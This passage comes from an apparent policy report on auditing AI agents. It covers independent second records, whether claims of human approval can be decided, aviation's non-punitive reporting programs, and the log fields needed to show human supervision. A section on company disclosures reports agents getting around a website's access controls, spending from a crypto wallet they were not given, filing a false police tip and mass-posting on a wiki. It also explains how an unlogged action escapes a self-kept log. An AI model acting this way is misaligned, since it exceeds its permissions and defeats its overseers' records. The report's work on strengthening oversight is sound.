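The method takes little extra time or storage. The relay typically added about a millisecond to each call, and the ledger took up less than three times as much space as the logs. But the tasks were coding jobs of at most seven minutes, with no human supervision. Where a product normally asks the user to confirm actions, the researchers had set the answers in advance.

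An approval may bypass both points where the ledger records. When Ruiz clicks "yes" in the harness's window, the click goes to the harness. If the harness then sends the word "approved" to the model, the ledger shows only that the harness sent it. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that an outside record can be used to check what an agent requested and did, but almost no evidence that it can show whether a person was in charge.

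### What it takes to settle a claim

Matching a log to a ledger shows whether the log is accurate. A self-regulator usually wants to know something more specific, such as whether a person approved every payment. According to Zhao, nobody can check a claim like that until it specifies a policy, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim, who writes those records, and a rule for reaching a verdict. These have to be fixed before anyone looks at the evidence. Otherwise, a firm that discovered a missing approval could decide that its policy never required one.

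In Zhao's example, an invented firm says that "a person approves every external email". A checkable version of this claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of a policy called P-7. Before such an email is sent, P-7 requires a signed-in person to approve a grant that names the recipient and contains the attachment's hash. This claim is narrower than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets one approval cover a batch of documents for the same recipient. The relevant records are the agent's log, the authorization server's log of grants, and the log of the mail gateway, which every external email has to pass through.

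The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish that even one covered email broke the policy. It is *supported* if there is evidence that the records include every covered email and each one complied. In all other cases it is *undecidable*, and the auditor has to name the record that is missing. Zhao works through five situations:

| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's settings, which let it email anyone and include an approval step | Undecidable, because settings don't show what the agent sent |
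| An email for which all three logs agree | This email complied |
| An email with a "yes" in the agent's chat window but no grant on the server | This email broke the policy, so the claim is contradicted |
| An email with no grant in the agent's log, sent in an hour for which the server's log is lost | Undecidable for this email |
| Four emails in the gateway's log but three in the agent's signed and hash-chained log | Undecidable for the fourth email |

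The fourth email in the last row doesn't prove that the agent hid an action, even though the server has no grant for it. The gateway recorded only the account that sent the email, and a person may have used the same account. To fix this, the gateway would need to record which program sent each email.

The chat confirmation from the user called Alvarez is weaker evidence than a grant, partly because the agent's own software recorded it. A grant under P-7 also names the recipient and every file it covers, so a "yes" to one email can't count as approval for a different one. A confirmation could include the same details, but the auditor would have to rely on the software's record that they were on the screen.

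A vague grant loses this advantage. Zhao points out that the minimum audit fields in the AIMS draft include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient. A log with only those fields could show that Alvarez had allowed the agent to send email, but not whether Alvarez had allowed this particular email. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026), a proposed companion to that draft, would add a signed record tied to the exact request that went out.

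The standard deliberately makes a claim harder to support than to contradict. One bad email contradicts the claim if the server's log is complete, but supporting the claim requires matching every email the gateway delivered that month. Firms would probably dislike a standard that left most of their claims undecidable. Still, an undecidable verdict shows the firm exactly what to start recording, and it keeps the auditor from treating a lost log as proof of guilt or innocence.

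### Two histories with the same log

Zhao proves that a firm's own log can't support some claims, however well the firm protects it. For example, an agent might send two emails in March, both with valid grants, and log them. If it also sent a third email without a grant and left it out, the log would be identical.

An auditor who reads only that log has to reach the same verdict in both versions of March. "Supported" would be wrong in the second version and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so an auditor who wants never to be wrong can only answer "undecidable". Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints don't help, because the unlogged email changes none of them. The auditor can distinguish the versions by checking the gateway's log, which contains two emails in one version and three in the other.

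More generally, no set of records can show that nobody broke the policy if someone could have broken it without changing those records. For example, if only the harness recorded whether a person clicked "yes" to approve an action, its log can be the same whether or not anyone clicked.

The proof is sound, but it requires that the auditor never be wrong. Financial auditors and regulators accept some risk of error and work from samples. Suppose an examiner picks 299 emails at random from a complete gateway log and finds all of them in the agent's log. If 1% of the emails were missing from the agent's log, the chance of that result would be 0.99^299, or just under 5%. So the examiner could be fairly confident that the agent had logged at least 99% of its emails. The proof still applies in one respect, because the examiner needed the gateway's log to draw the sample from. A sample from the agent's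 log would contain only emails that the agent had logged.

### How independent is the second writer?

The proofs assume that the second writer is outside the audited party's control and accurately records whatever passes through it, but either assumption can fail in practice.

In the email case, the audited party is the agent and the team that runs it, while other teams at the same firm run the gateway and the authorization server. That is independent enough for a manager checking on one team. For a self-regulator, the audited party is the whole firm, which owns all three logs. Having separate teams still gives some protection, because several teams would have to cooperate to falsify the logs, and any of them might refuse or report it. But the firm's management could order all of them to change their records, and in Zhao's example nobody outside the firm holds a checkpoint.

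*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, proposes that the user, the agent and the outside service each keep records of their own conduct, linked by a shared identifier. The draft notes that an agent that records itself can't give a third party proof that the agent could not later deny. Agents' operators may store the records themselves, but according to the draft this requires more trust in the operator.

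An outside company may not be independent either, since a firm that sells logging services to brokers wants to keep its customers. The planned AI standards body would face a more direct conflict, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make both the models and some of the harnesses. If a bank uses an agent, an auditor can reasonably use the model provider's records to check what the bank's harness did. But Anthropic is both the provider and the audited party when it uses its own agent, so its copy of the model's traffic is not an independent record.

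The accuracy of the second record matters most when a missing entry counts as a violation. Suppose a firm's agents send 50,000 emails in a month, each with a valid grant, and the authorization server fails to log one grant in 10,000. The comparison would show about five violations that never happened. An honest firm could look worse than one whose server logged every grant but whose staff approved every request without reading it. A self-regulator would have to check how reliable the second record is, and let the firm explain an unmatched action before treating it as a breach.

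### Who could keep the second record

Some candidates already record what agents do in the course of their ordinary business:

| Second writer | What it can confirm | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The text that went to the model and the model's replies | Whether the action happened, clicks in the harness's window, and work done with another provider's model |
| Mail gateway | The sending account, recipient, time and attachment | Who or what used the account, and messages sent by another route |
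| Payment network | The amount, the accounts and the time | What the payer intended and whether anyone approved the payment |
| Code host | What changed in the code, when, and under which account | The agent's session, the commands it ran, and any work it never submitted |

The model provider has the broadest view, because almost everything an agent does begins with text from the model, but its records cover requests rather than their effects. A payment network records the payments that were made and little else. If P3 paid Vega twice, the network's records would show both payments whatever P3's log contained, but they would not show whether Ruiz had studied the request or never received it.

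A code host, such as GitHub, can refuse an action as well as record it. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose that an agent's sessions produce a signed statement tied to the resulting code change, and that the host block any change without one. Kainan and Hershman work at JFrog, which sells software for managing code releases, and they describe a design rather than results. They warn that a valid signature doesn't show that the statement is true or includes every session. GitHub also treats a skipped required check as passed, so a firm that wanted to block changes without a statement would have to make the check fail when the statement was missing.

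A second writer is much more useful when the system blocks actions that bypass it, because the record is complete only if the agent can't act without going through that writer. If an agent can send files by chat as well as by email, even a perfect log from the email gateway misses the files sent by chat. In their main test, Dai and colleagues blocked every network route except the one through their relay. Few firms could do that for an agent whose job is to use the web, but firms could do it for payments, trades and outgoing email.

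None of the four candidates reliably records a human approval. The best record would come from an authorization server that an outside company runs, if the firm can't edit the server's log. Even then, the firm would normally decide who has an account. A dishonest administrator could reset Ruiz's login and approve payments as Ruiz, so the outside company would also have to log resets.

### Why trades are easier to check

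Exchanges already keep a second record of stock trades. They must send it to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) in a prescribed format, with order IDs that match the broker's. A mail company or a bank has no such duty to an AI self-regulator, which would probably have to get the records through the firm it was auditing. The firm could edit them without detection unless the mail company or bank had signed them.

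Every trade a broker makes on an exchange also leaves a record there, but an agent's task may leave partial records with five different companies. For invoice 311, the model provider would have P3's request, the authorization server would have Ruiz's approval, and the bank would have the payment. These three records might share no identifier.

The two sides of a trade also usually have opposing interests. If a broker reports a price of $20.30 but the other side received $20.00, the other side has a reason to object. Similarly, Vega would complain if its invoice went unpaid. But the recipient of a leaked file might be glad to have it, and a mail gateway is unaffected by whether an email was approved.

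Opposing interests do not guarantee a reliable check, even in finance. In the PXRE trades of 1994, one dealer asked for the others' reports to be held back, and they went in late. An exchange also has no record of an order that never left the broker. Agents do many more things that leave no outside record, such as reading a customer's file on the firm's own computers.

Zhao recommends that standards require a named second writer for every class of consequential action, and routine reconciliation of that writer's record with the agent's. That would work for payments and external email, where the second record mostly exists already and needs only a few fields for matching. For internal events, a self-regulator could require firms to route the most sensitive ones, such as approvals of large payments, through an outside service. It would have to accept that some claims about the rest can't be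 confirmed or refuted.

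## Using records to punish or to learn

Only Ruiz knows whether anyone read the request to pay Vega. If Ruiz would be fired for admitting to approving it unread, the firm will probably never find out, and other reviewers will keep working under the same conditions. But if admitting this always protected reviewers from punishment, a reviewer who never read any requests would have little to fear.

Any regulator that depends on people's own accounts faces a conflict between using them to punish and using them to learn. People who expect punishment tend to report less and write less down, but a promise not to punish them can protect wrongdoing. US aviation has dealt with this problem for about fifty years, mostly by protecting different records in different ways.

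### What aviation protects

In April 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, invited people in aviation to report safety problems, including their own mistakes. It soon concluded that they would report more freely to someone else, so in August it arranged for NASA to receive the reports.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how NASA removes names from safety reports. Each report has a strip with the reporter's name. NASA stamps the strip with the time, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. It also deletes anything else that might identify the people involved. But if a report describes a crime or an accident, NASA forwards it to investigators with the names still on it.

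Apart from those two exceptions, a federal regulation still in force in February 2026 bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement. If the FAA learns of the same mistake in another way, for example from radar, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule. But it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot can prove they reported the mistake to NASA within ten days. The violation must also have been inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or evidence of incompetence, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

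Many airlines run their own programs, in which employees submit reports to the company. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), a committee of three people, one each from management, the employees and the FAA, decides whether to accept each report. If they can't agree about an apparent violation, the FAA's representative decides. The FAA takes no action against an employee whose report the committee accepts, though the employee may have to complete extra training.

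The committee must reject reports of reckless or intentional violations. It must also reject reports that involve crime, drugs, alcohol or intentional falsification, and the FAA can use all of such a report as evidence. If the committee rejects a report only because the conduct was reckless, the FAA can use basic facts such as the date, flight number and apparent violation to start its own investigation, but not the rest of the report.

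In flight-data monitoring, airlines collect digital data from routine flights and look for risky patterns, such as steep descents, without relying on anyone to admit a mistake. They keep the data on individual flights and send the FAA summaries, such as the average maximum rate of descent below 2,000 feet at each airport. The FAA can't use the flight data or the summaries in enforcement, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

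According to the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), airlines and pilots' associations said they would leave the program without that protection. The FAA had wanted to keep the power to order corrective measures based on the data, but gave it up after they objected. It can still send inspectors wherever the summaries suggest a problem and penalize violations they observe directly. The program remains voluntary, and in January 2026 the FAA proposed to keep collecting the data, as PolicyRisk's *Pilots' Data Dashboards Get FAA Green Light* (2026) reported.

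Airliners must carry cockpit voice recorders, which capture everything the crew says. Investigators use the recordings to find the causes of accidents, but the FAA may not use them to fine a pilot or take away a licence. That limit does not apply to criminal prosecutors.

Legal protection doesn't help if the recording is lost. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. Its cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours, and nobody switched it off in time to save the audio of the accident. Congress has since required recorders that keep 25 hours.

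### When the committee accepted a death

On January 16, 2006, in El Paso, Texas, a mechanic was looking for an oil leak while two pilots ran the engine, and the engine killed him or her. Within a day, the pilots had reported the accident to their airline's reporting program, and the program's committee accepted the report. The FAA's representative on the committee had once flown for the same airline. When another inspector complained about the decision, the representative passed confidential information about the complaint to the airline.

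The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits* (2009) argued that accidents don't belong in such programs, because immunity is meant to obtain information that would otherwise stay hidden, and the government investigates accidents anyway. The auditors tried to find out how many other accidents airlines had accepted into the program, but its confidentiality rules kept them from seeing the data. The FAA's 2020 guidance defines reckless and intentional conduct more clearly, but it still doesn't list accidents among its exclusions.

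The auditors found that some committees treated the program as an amnesty. Many pilots thought it too harsh and regarded even extra training as punishment. Pilots at American Airlines, Comair and US Airways left their programs in disputes over how the companies had treated people who filed reports.

### What happens to reporting under immunity

In the best-known case, a freedom-of-information law required Denmark's aviation regulator to release the contents of incident reports in 1997. In 1998 the regulator received half as many reports as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007).

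In 2001 Denmark's parliament made flight safety reporting mandatory, confidential and non-punitive. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) explains that people who report within 72 hours are immune from penalties unless the event involved an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Failing to report is an offence, and so is revealing a reporter's identity. An employer can still retrain a reporter or take a controller off some duties, as long as the aim is safety and not punishment.

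Air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before, according to GAIN Working Group E, an international aviation-safety group. But reports of aircraft coming too close to each other rose only from 15 to between 40 and 50. Most of the increase therefore came from events that controllers had hardly ever reported before. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) puts the increase in flight operations reports, the kind pilots file, at just over 75%.

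These figures can't isolate the effect of immunity, because the law also made failing to report an offence and the regulator issued lists of what to report. Cases in which people lost protection are better evidence that fear of punishment affects reporting. In 2000 the Dutch authorities prosecuted three controllers over a runway incident at Amsterdam's airport, and controllers' reports then halved, according to Flight International. Dekker and Laursen describe the same pattern elsewhere. Reporting rose greatly under confidentiality and fell sharply when courts threatened to expose reporters, though their evidence includes the Danish case.

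None of this shows that flying became safer. The number of reports equals the number of events multiplied by the share of them that people report. If controllers report 10% of 200 near misses one year and 60% of 100 the next, reports triple from 20 to 60 even though near misses halve.

Reports from Danish private pilots illustrate the difficulty. In autumn 2002, the regulator ran a campaign about runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it shouldn't be. The regulator counted 23 incursions in 2002, 52 in 2003, and 31, 18 and 9 in the next three years. The campaign may have caused the jump by teaching pilots what to report. The later fall could mean that incursions became rarer or that pilots lost interest in reporting them. Only a count that doesn't depend on reports, such as one from radar, could show which happened.

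Reviewers can count the harmful events that hospital staff fail to report by looking for harm in patients' charts. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospital staff had reported only 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. In about seven in ten of the unreported cases, staff had not thought they should report the event, so immunity from punishment would not have helped.

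Protecting hospital staff from punishment can increase reporting. The Department of Veterans Affairs introduced a program that kept safety reports separate from discipline, except in cases of crime, deliberately unsafe acts, substance abuse or patient abuse. Bagian and colleagues (2001) found that reported events rose 30-fold, though the department had also trained staff and changed its procedures.

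A high count of recorded errors can even be a good sign. Edmondson (1996) studied eight hospital units and found that the better-led ones had higher recorded rates of medication errors, apparently because nurses there felt free to discuss mistakes.

### Credit instead of immunity in finance

Financial regulators, by contrast, search the CAT for suspicious trading and then use the same records to prosecute it. Reporting an illegal trade on time doesn't protect the broker. This works for trades because an exchange keeps its own record, so a broker gains little by leaving a trade out of its reports. It works less well for conversations, because bankers can hold them on channels their firms don't record, as some did on WhatsApp.

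Regulators offer credit for self-reporting. A firm that reveals and fixes its own violation gets a smaller penalty, or occasionally none. The SEC set out its policy in 2001, when it charged an employee responsible for false accounting but took no action against the company, which had uncovered it. FINRA gives credit only for cooperation beyond what its rules require, and those rules already require firms to report their more serious violations within 30 days of concluding that a violation occurred.

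Self-reporting can save a firm a lot of money. In September 2024 the SEC announced settlements with 12 firms over unrecorded messages. Eleven paid more than $88 million in total, while Qatalyst Partners, which had reported itself, paid nothing.

But credit is a weak incentive to reveal what nobody else would discover. A firm that cares only about money will confess if the reduced fine is lower than the full fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If the full fine is $1 million, the reduced fine must be below $500,000 when that chance is 50%, and below $20,000 when it is 2%. An approval given without reading is very hard to detect, so a discount would rarely lead a firm to report one. The discount also goes to the firm, while the employee may lose their job.

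### The AI companies' disclosures

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began to publish accounts of their own agents' misbehaviour. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI disclosed six incidents on September 16 and was introducing a process for reporting safety issues internally. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI's page listed 19 incidents by mid-October.

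Other developers can learn from these reports. In one case, a model got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. OpenAI disclosed that an automated grader had marked some of the model's responses as correct, which could encourage similar behaviour if the grades were used in training. It also listed its remedies, such as blocking models from the live internet during training and evaluation.

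The delays have drawn criticism. Most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June, but OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later. On June 26, for example, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered the payment in September and disclosed it in October.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described actions Claude models took on real websites. In July, one model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026).

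A reporting deadline would shorten only part of these delays. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report other serious harm. The reports go to the authorities, not the public. The days are counted from when the company becomes aware of the incident, which for the wallet payment was not until September. Finding the payment in June would have required better monitoring.

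In another case, OpenAI knew its agents had misbehaved and did not tell the public. The agents had written at least 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks and kept it hidden. OpenAI said it had regarded the episode as similar to misbehaviour it had already shared. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the posts had since disappeared, but outside researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history. That history was a record kept independently of OpenAI, which acknowledged the incident after the researchers published.

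The 19 cases don't show whether OpenAI's agents misbehave more than other companies' agents, because a company that looks harder will find more cases. A self-regulator that punished the company with the most reported cases would discourage companies from looking. But one that accepted every report without question would let each company decide what the public learns.

### Two channels for agent incidents

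A self-regulator could give people a protected way to report incidents while requiring firms to keep logs that it can use for discipline:

| | Protected incident report | Mandatory log |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates it | Anyone who made or noticed a mistake | The firm's systems and outside services |
| Who receives it | A separate office that removes names and can't punish anyone | The firm, and the self-regulator on request |
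| When | Within ten days of the event or its discovery | As each event happens |
| Use in discipline | Only if it describes an excluded act, such as fraud | Always allowed |
| What it explains best | Why something went wrong | What happened and when |

A firm must not be able to hide a log by attaching it to a report. US hospital law already has such a rule. Since 2005, it has kept reports to specialist safety organizations out of most lawsuits and disciplinary cases, but sending a copy of a patient's medical record with a report does not protect the original.

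The office would also have to remove more than names, because anyone with access to the firm's log could identify Ruiz from a report about a $4,800 payment to Vega. The office might publish only that a reviewer had approved a payment to new bank details, which would be safer for Ruiz but less useful to other firms.

Immunity makes more sense for employees than for firms, because firms choose the staffing, the software and the number of requests. Firms could instead get credit for reporting promptly. A ban on retaliation is also different from immunity. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI promises not to retaliate against staff who raise concerns in good faith, but this does not necessarily protect someone who reports having caused a danger.

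### A supervisor who admits to not reading

Suppose Ruiz learns the next day that the $4,800 went to a thief, and reports having approved the payment without reading the request, on a day with 900 requests. The log shows that the request mentioned the new bank details and that Ruiz approved it four seconds later.

Someone has already suffered a loss, so a rule like NASA's exclusion of accidents might disqualify the report. That rule does little harm in aviation, because investigators will study the accident anyway. Here, investigators would know about the four seconds but not the reason for them. They would need the report to learn that Ruiz had stopped reading, and why, so the report seems worth protecting even after a loss, at least if the firm can repay the loss.

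Falsification is a harder problem. The FAA's earlier guidance excluded the case of a first officer who reported completing an outside inspection but had not checked the top of the wing for ice. If Ruiz pressed a button labelled "I have reviewed this payment" without reviewing it, that was also a knowingly false statement. If the label was only "Allow payment", Ruiz was careless but did not lie.

A self-regulator that made reviewers certify every review could therefore exclude the admissions it most needs. It would do better to make an exception for people who promptly correct their own false certifications, but still exclude those who lie to cover up a mistake.

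The committee would also have to decide whether Ruiz was reckless. GAIN Working Group E recommends a substitution test, which asks whether a colleague with similar experience would have done the same in that situation. Ruiz had 900 requests in eight hours, or 32 seconds for each, so many colleagues probably would have. If Ruiz had received only ten requests that day, the committee could reasonably call the approval reckless and reject the report.

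If the self-regulator accepted the report, Ruiz would face no penalty for this approval but might have to take further training. The firm would still owe Vega the money. The self-regulator could use the log in a case against the firm for giving one person 900 requests. It could also bring a case over Ruiz's other approvals if it found, without using the report, that for months Ruiz had approved nearly everything within four seconds. A limit of one waiver every five years, as in NASA's system, would stop Ruiz from avoiding penalties by filing a new report after each loss.

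Ruiz might have reported only because the theft was about to come out anyway. Pilots have the same incentive to write to NASA when they suspect that the FAA has noticed a mistake. The self-regulator would learn more from reports of near misses, such as a payment that Ruiz approved without reading but that the bank happened to reject.

### Workers whose review speed is on record

If a log meant to demonstrate supervision records when each request appeared and when the reviewer answered, it also shows how fast each reviewer works. An employer could use it to rank reviewers and get rid of the slowest, who may be the ones who read the requests. The others would learn to click faster, and supervision would get worse.

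Flight-data monitoring offers a partial remedy. At many US airlines, a representative of the pilots' union acts as a gatekeeper, and only the gatekeeper can find out who was flying and contact the crew about a problem. A firm could similarly let only a small team see individual review times, keep those times out of decisions about pay and dismissal, and send the self-regulator group averages. The groups would have to be large enough to protect people, since in a group of two, either member could work out the other's time from the average.

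The self-regulator would still need individual times when it had other evidence of a problem, such as a harmful payment. Reviewers should also be able to get their own records. Otherwise Ruiz would have to rely on the firm to confirm that there had been 900 requests that day.

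## The fields a log needs to show human supervision of an agent

To prove that 900 requests came in on the day of the theft, Ruiz would need a log of when each one appeared. To prove that the screen had hidden Vega's new bank details, Ruiz would also need a record of what it displayed. None of the main laws and technical standards for AI logs requires a firm to keep both.

### What existing texts require

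The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for logging and supervision. Article 12 requires that high-risk AI systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organization that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

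A firm could satisfy Article 12 with a log that shows none of this oversight. The Act lists what a log must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera against a database. Those logs must identify the people who verified the results. The Act has no such list for an agent that approves loans.

These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws in Annex I. Kainan and Hershman point out that the duties cover high-risk systems in operation and don't automatically cover a tool used to develop another product. An agent that handles refunds would probably not count as high-risk.

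Two draft standards may eventually supply the missing detail. According to Zhao, the international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, reached the final-draft stage in August 2026, and a European standard, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval in late September. Neither draft is freely available, and Zhao could not read them.

General rules for computer logs are older and simpler. Open Security Architecture's *AU-03 Content of Audit Records* reproduces a US government control that requires logs to record what happened, when, where, from what source, with what outcome, and who was involved. The control was written for ordinary software, where the person who logs in is usually the one who acts.

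The AIMS draft on agents' permissions is more specific. Its July 2026 text, the IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), requires seven items for each audit event:

- the agent's identifier
- the user or system it acts for, if any
- the tool or resource
- the action requested and whether the server allowed it
- the time and an identifier that links related records
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
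- any later withdrawal of permission, and its cause

With only these fields, the entries for a $160 refund and a $1,600 refund could be identical except for the time and identifier. The fields also don't show whether the action succeeded.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, fills one of these gaps. Its AI Security Verification Standard requires firms to check that their logs capture "approver identity, timestamp, action parameters, and decision outcomes". The requirement covers only security-critical "proactive" actions, which apparently means those an agent starts on its own. Compliance is voluntary unless a customer or regulator insists on it.

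Munoz proposes a signed record of each decision, made before the agent acts and containing a hash of the request. A closing record then contains a hash of the request that was sent. If software changed a $160 refund to $1,600 in between, the hashes would differ. But software may make the decision, and the field for the person the agent acts for is optional. The implementation Munoz describes leaves it blank.

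Kühlewind and Birkholz want separate records for conversations with users, actions, delegations and changes of permission. An auditor could replay the permission changes to work out what an agent was allowed to do at any moment. Both proposals are individual submissions that the IETF has not adopted.

Kainan and Hershman propose a format called Agentic Process Evidence, which combines detailed session logs with a signed summary of the whole task. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats many companies use to monitor software, also has conventions for AI agents, which it still labelled as in development in late 2025. The conventions gave standard names to the agent, the model and the tool, but made it optional to record a tool's arguments (the details it receives, such as an amount) and results.

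| Text | Status | Action | Arguments | Approver | What the approver saw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Law, not yet applicable | "Events" | Not specified | Only for biometric identification | No | Not specified |
| ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1 | Late drafts | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Open Security Architecture | US government control | Yes | No | Not separately | No | Yes |
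| IETF draft (AIMS) | Draft | Yes | No | Only the user the agent acts for | No | Only whether the server allowed it |
| OWASP | Voluntary standard | Security-critical ones | Yes | Yes | No | Outcome of the decision |
| Munoz | Individual draft | Yes | As a hash | No | No | Closing status |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | Individual draft | Yes | Not in its example | Yes | Only the conversation | In the outside service's record |
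| Kainan and Hershman | Company proposal | Yes | In the session log | Optional | No | Yes |
| OpenTelemetry | In development (late 2025) | Yes | Optional | No | No | Optional |

None of the available texts has a field for what was on the approver's screen.

A field can be present but uninformative. In Kainan and Hershman's example of coding with a person involved, the same developer is listed as both the owner and the reviewer of the work. In their customer-support example, an agent denies a refund 17 seconds after starting, with no person involved. The result field is "COMPLETED", so an examiner would have to read the prose summary to learn that the refund was denied.

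### A minimum record

The record below is a synthesis of these texts and of the failures that earlier cases revealed. No standards body has adopted it.

| Group | Fields | Question it answers | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment and version | Agent, configuration and who set it, harness, tools, model used | What was running? | Nobody can find the faulty setting |
| Task and requester | Instruction, who gave it, owner of the process, what the agent read | What was the agent supposed to do? | An agent that exceeded its task looks obedient |
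| Action with arguments | Tool, arguments as proposed, arguments as executed | What did the agent want to do, and what did it do? | A $1,600 refund looks like a $160 one |
| Policy in force | Name and version | Did this action need approval? | The firm can decide afterwards that it did not |
| Grant and approver | Grant, its limits and end date, who approved it | Who allowed this exact action? | The harness can record a "yes" that nobody gave |
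| What was shown | Content, times, answers on offer | What could the approver have known and done? | A reviewer takes the blame for a fact the screen hid |
| Decision | Approved, edited, refused or unanswered, with any change and reason | What did the person contribute? | A careful correction looks like a click |
| Outcome | Result, time, final values | Did the action happen? | A failed or repeated payment looks normal |
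| Second record | Who keeps it, and its identifier there | Can anyone else confirm this? | A false entry goes unnoticed |

The version fields need more detail than a single model name. Kainan and Hershman's format has one field for the model the harness requested and another for the model that answered, because a provider can point a general model name to a newer release. Zhao has urged the US standards institute, NIST, to have developers document the definitions of a model's tools along with the model. If a new version of a payment tool counted in cents instead of dollars, the same request would pay a hundredth as much. NIST's July 2026 draft on AI documentation covers datasets and models but leaves whole systems for later, so it has no standard field for an approval step.

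The firm would need a dated staff register listing each approver's training, role and spending limit, because a log entry can't establish that Ruiz was qualified to approve a refund. An examiner could look up the approver named in the log in this register, which would also be a convenient way to document what Article 26 requires.

The weakest group of fields covers what the human was shown, because normally only the harness records it. If Ruiz confirms a payment through the authorization server, the server can display the amount and recipient itself and keep a copy of what it displayed. But according to the IETF draft, the existing protocol for such requests is not well suited to approvals in the middle of a task.

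### A refund that a person reduced

On December 1, 2026, a customer complains about paying $40 a month for a data service from June to November, after cancelling it on May 31. Chen gives the complaint to a support agent, R2, which proposes a refund of $240 for the six months. Ruiz checks the account, sees that the customer cancelled on July 31, and reduces the refund to $160. In a simplified form, the record would be:

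```
record      E-5012, ticket 7741, 2026-12-01
deployment  agent R2, configuration 3.4 (set by osei), harness 8.1,
            refund tool 2.0, model M6 requested, M6-1120 used
task        09:12:40  refund any data fees owed (requested by chen)
            process owner: malik
read        email from customer C-208 (hash 61fa)
proposed    09:14:05  refund(C-208, 240.00, card-1)
policy      REF-2, version 5: a person must approve refunds over 100.00
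shown       09:20:10  layout 12: amount, card, customer's email
            09:20:31  account history (hash 90be), opened by ruiz
            answers on offer: approve, edit, refuse, ask
decision    09:21:58  ruiz edits and approves: 240.00 -> 160.00
            reason: cancelled July 31, not May 31
grant       G-90, approved by ruiz: refund 160.00 to card-1 of C-208,
            once, before 09:36:58
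executed    09:22:01  refund(C-208, 160.00, card-1)
outcome     09:22:03  paid 160.00
second      payment service, refund 88213
```

The log has to record the proposed and final amounts in separate fields. If it kept only the final amount, it would look as if R2 had got the refund right and Ruiz had simply agreed. If it kept only the proposal, it would look as if Ruiz had approved $240 and the firm had underpaid the customer by $80.

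An examiner could put four questions to this record.

To check whether someone approved this exact payment before it went out, the examiner gets grant G-90 from the authorization server and refund 88213 from the payment service. Both are for $160 to the same card, and the payment came after the approval and before the grant expired. The staff register shows whether Ruiz was allowed to approve that amount. If the harness had ignored the edit and paid $240, the amounts would not match.

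The account history was open for 87 seconds before the decision, so Ruiz could have read it. The firm can produce the page that matches hash 90be, and that page contains the July 31 date, which is not in the customer's email. Ruiz's reason cites that date, which is good evidence that Ruiz read the history and much better evidence than the 87 seconds alone.

R2 proposed $240 because it relied on the date the customer gave in an email, the only document it read. The examiner would then ask Osei whether configuration 3.4 gave R2 access to account histories. If it did not, the same mistake could affect every refund R2 handled under that configuration.

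The examiner can't tell from the record whether customer C-208 got a second refund, because another payment would not have changed the record. The examiner has to ask the payment service for every refund to C-208 and check that the firm has a record of each one.

### Which actions to record

Surapani and colleagues count both reading a file and sending money as tool invocations, and argue that both need permission, although the consequences differ. A firm can reasonably keep the full record for actions that need a person's approval or are hard to undo, such as payments, external emails, deletions and changes to permissions. For other actions, recording the agent, task, tool, arguments, time and result should usually be enough.

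The firm still needs those shorter records because small actions can add up. Under policy REF-2, R2 can refund up to $100 without asking anyone. If it refunded the same customer $99 50 times, it would give away $4,950 without needing approval. Surapani and colleagues identify limits on the combined effect of many actions as one of the main unsolved problems in controlling agents. A firm can't set such a limit, or discover that an agent has evaded it, unless it records the small actions.

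### Batches, automatic approvals and refusals

If Ruiz approves 380 routine refunds together, the log should contain one approval with the full list and the total. Each payment should have its own action record that refers back to that approval. The log should also show which refunds Ruiz opened. If the harness instead wrote 380 approvals under Ruiz's name, the log would make it look as if Ruiz had reviewed each refund individually.

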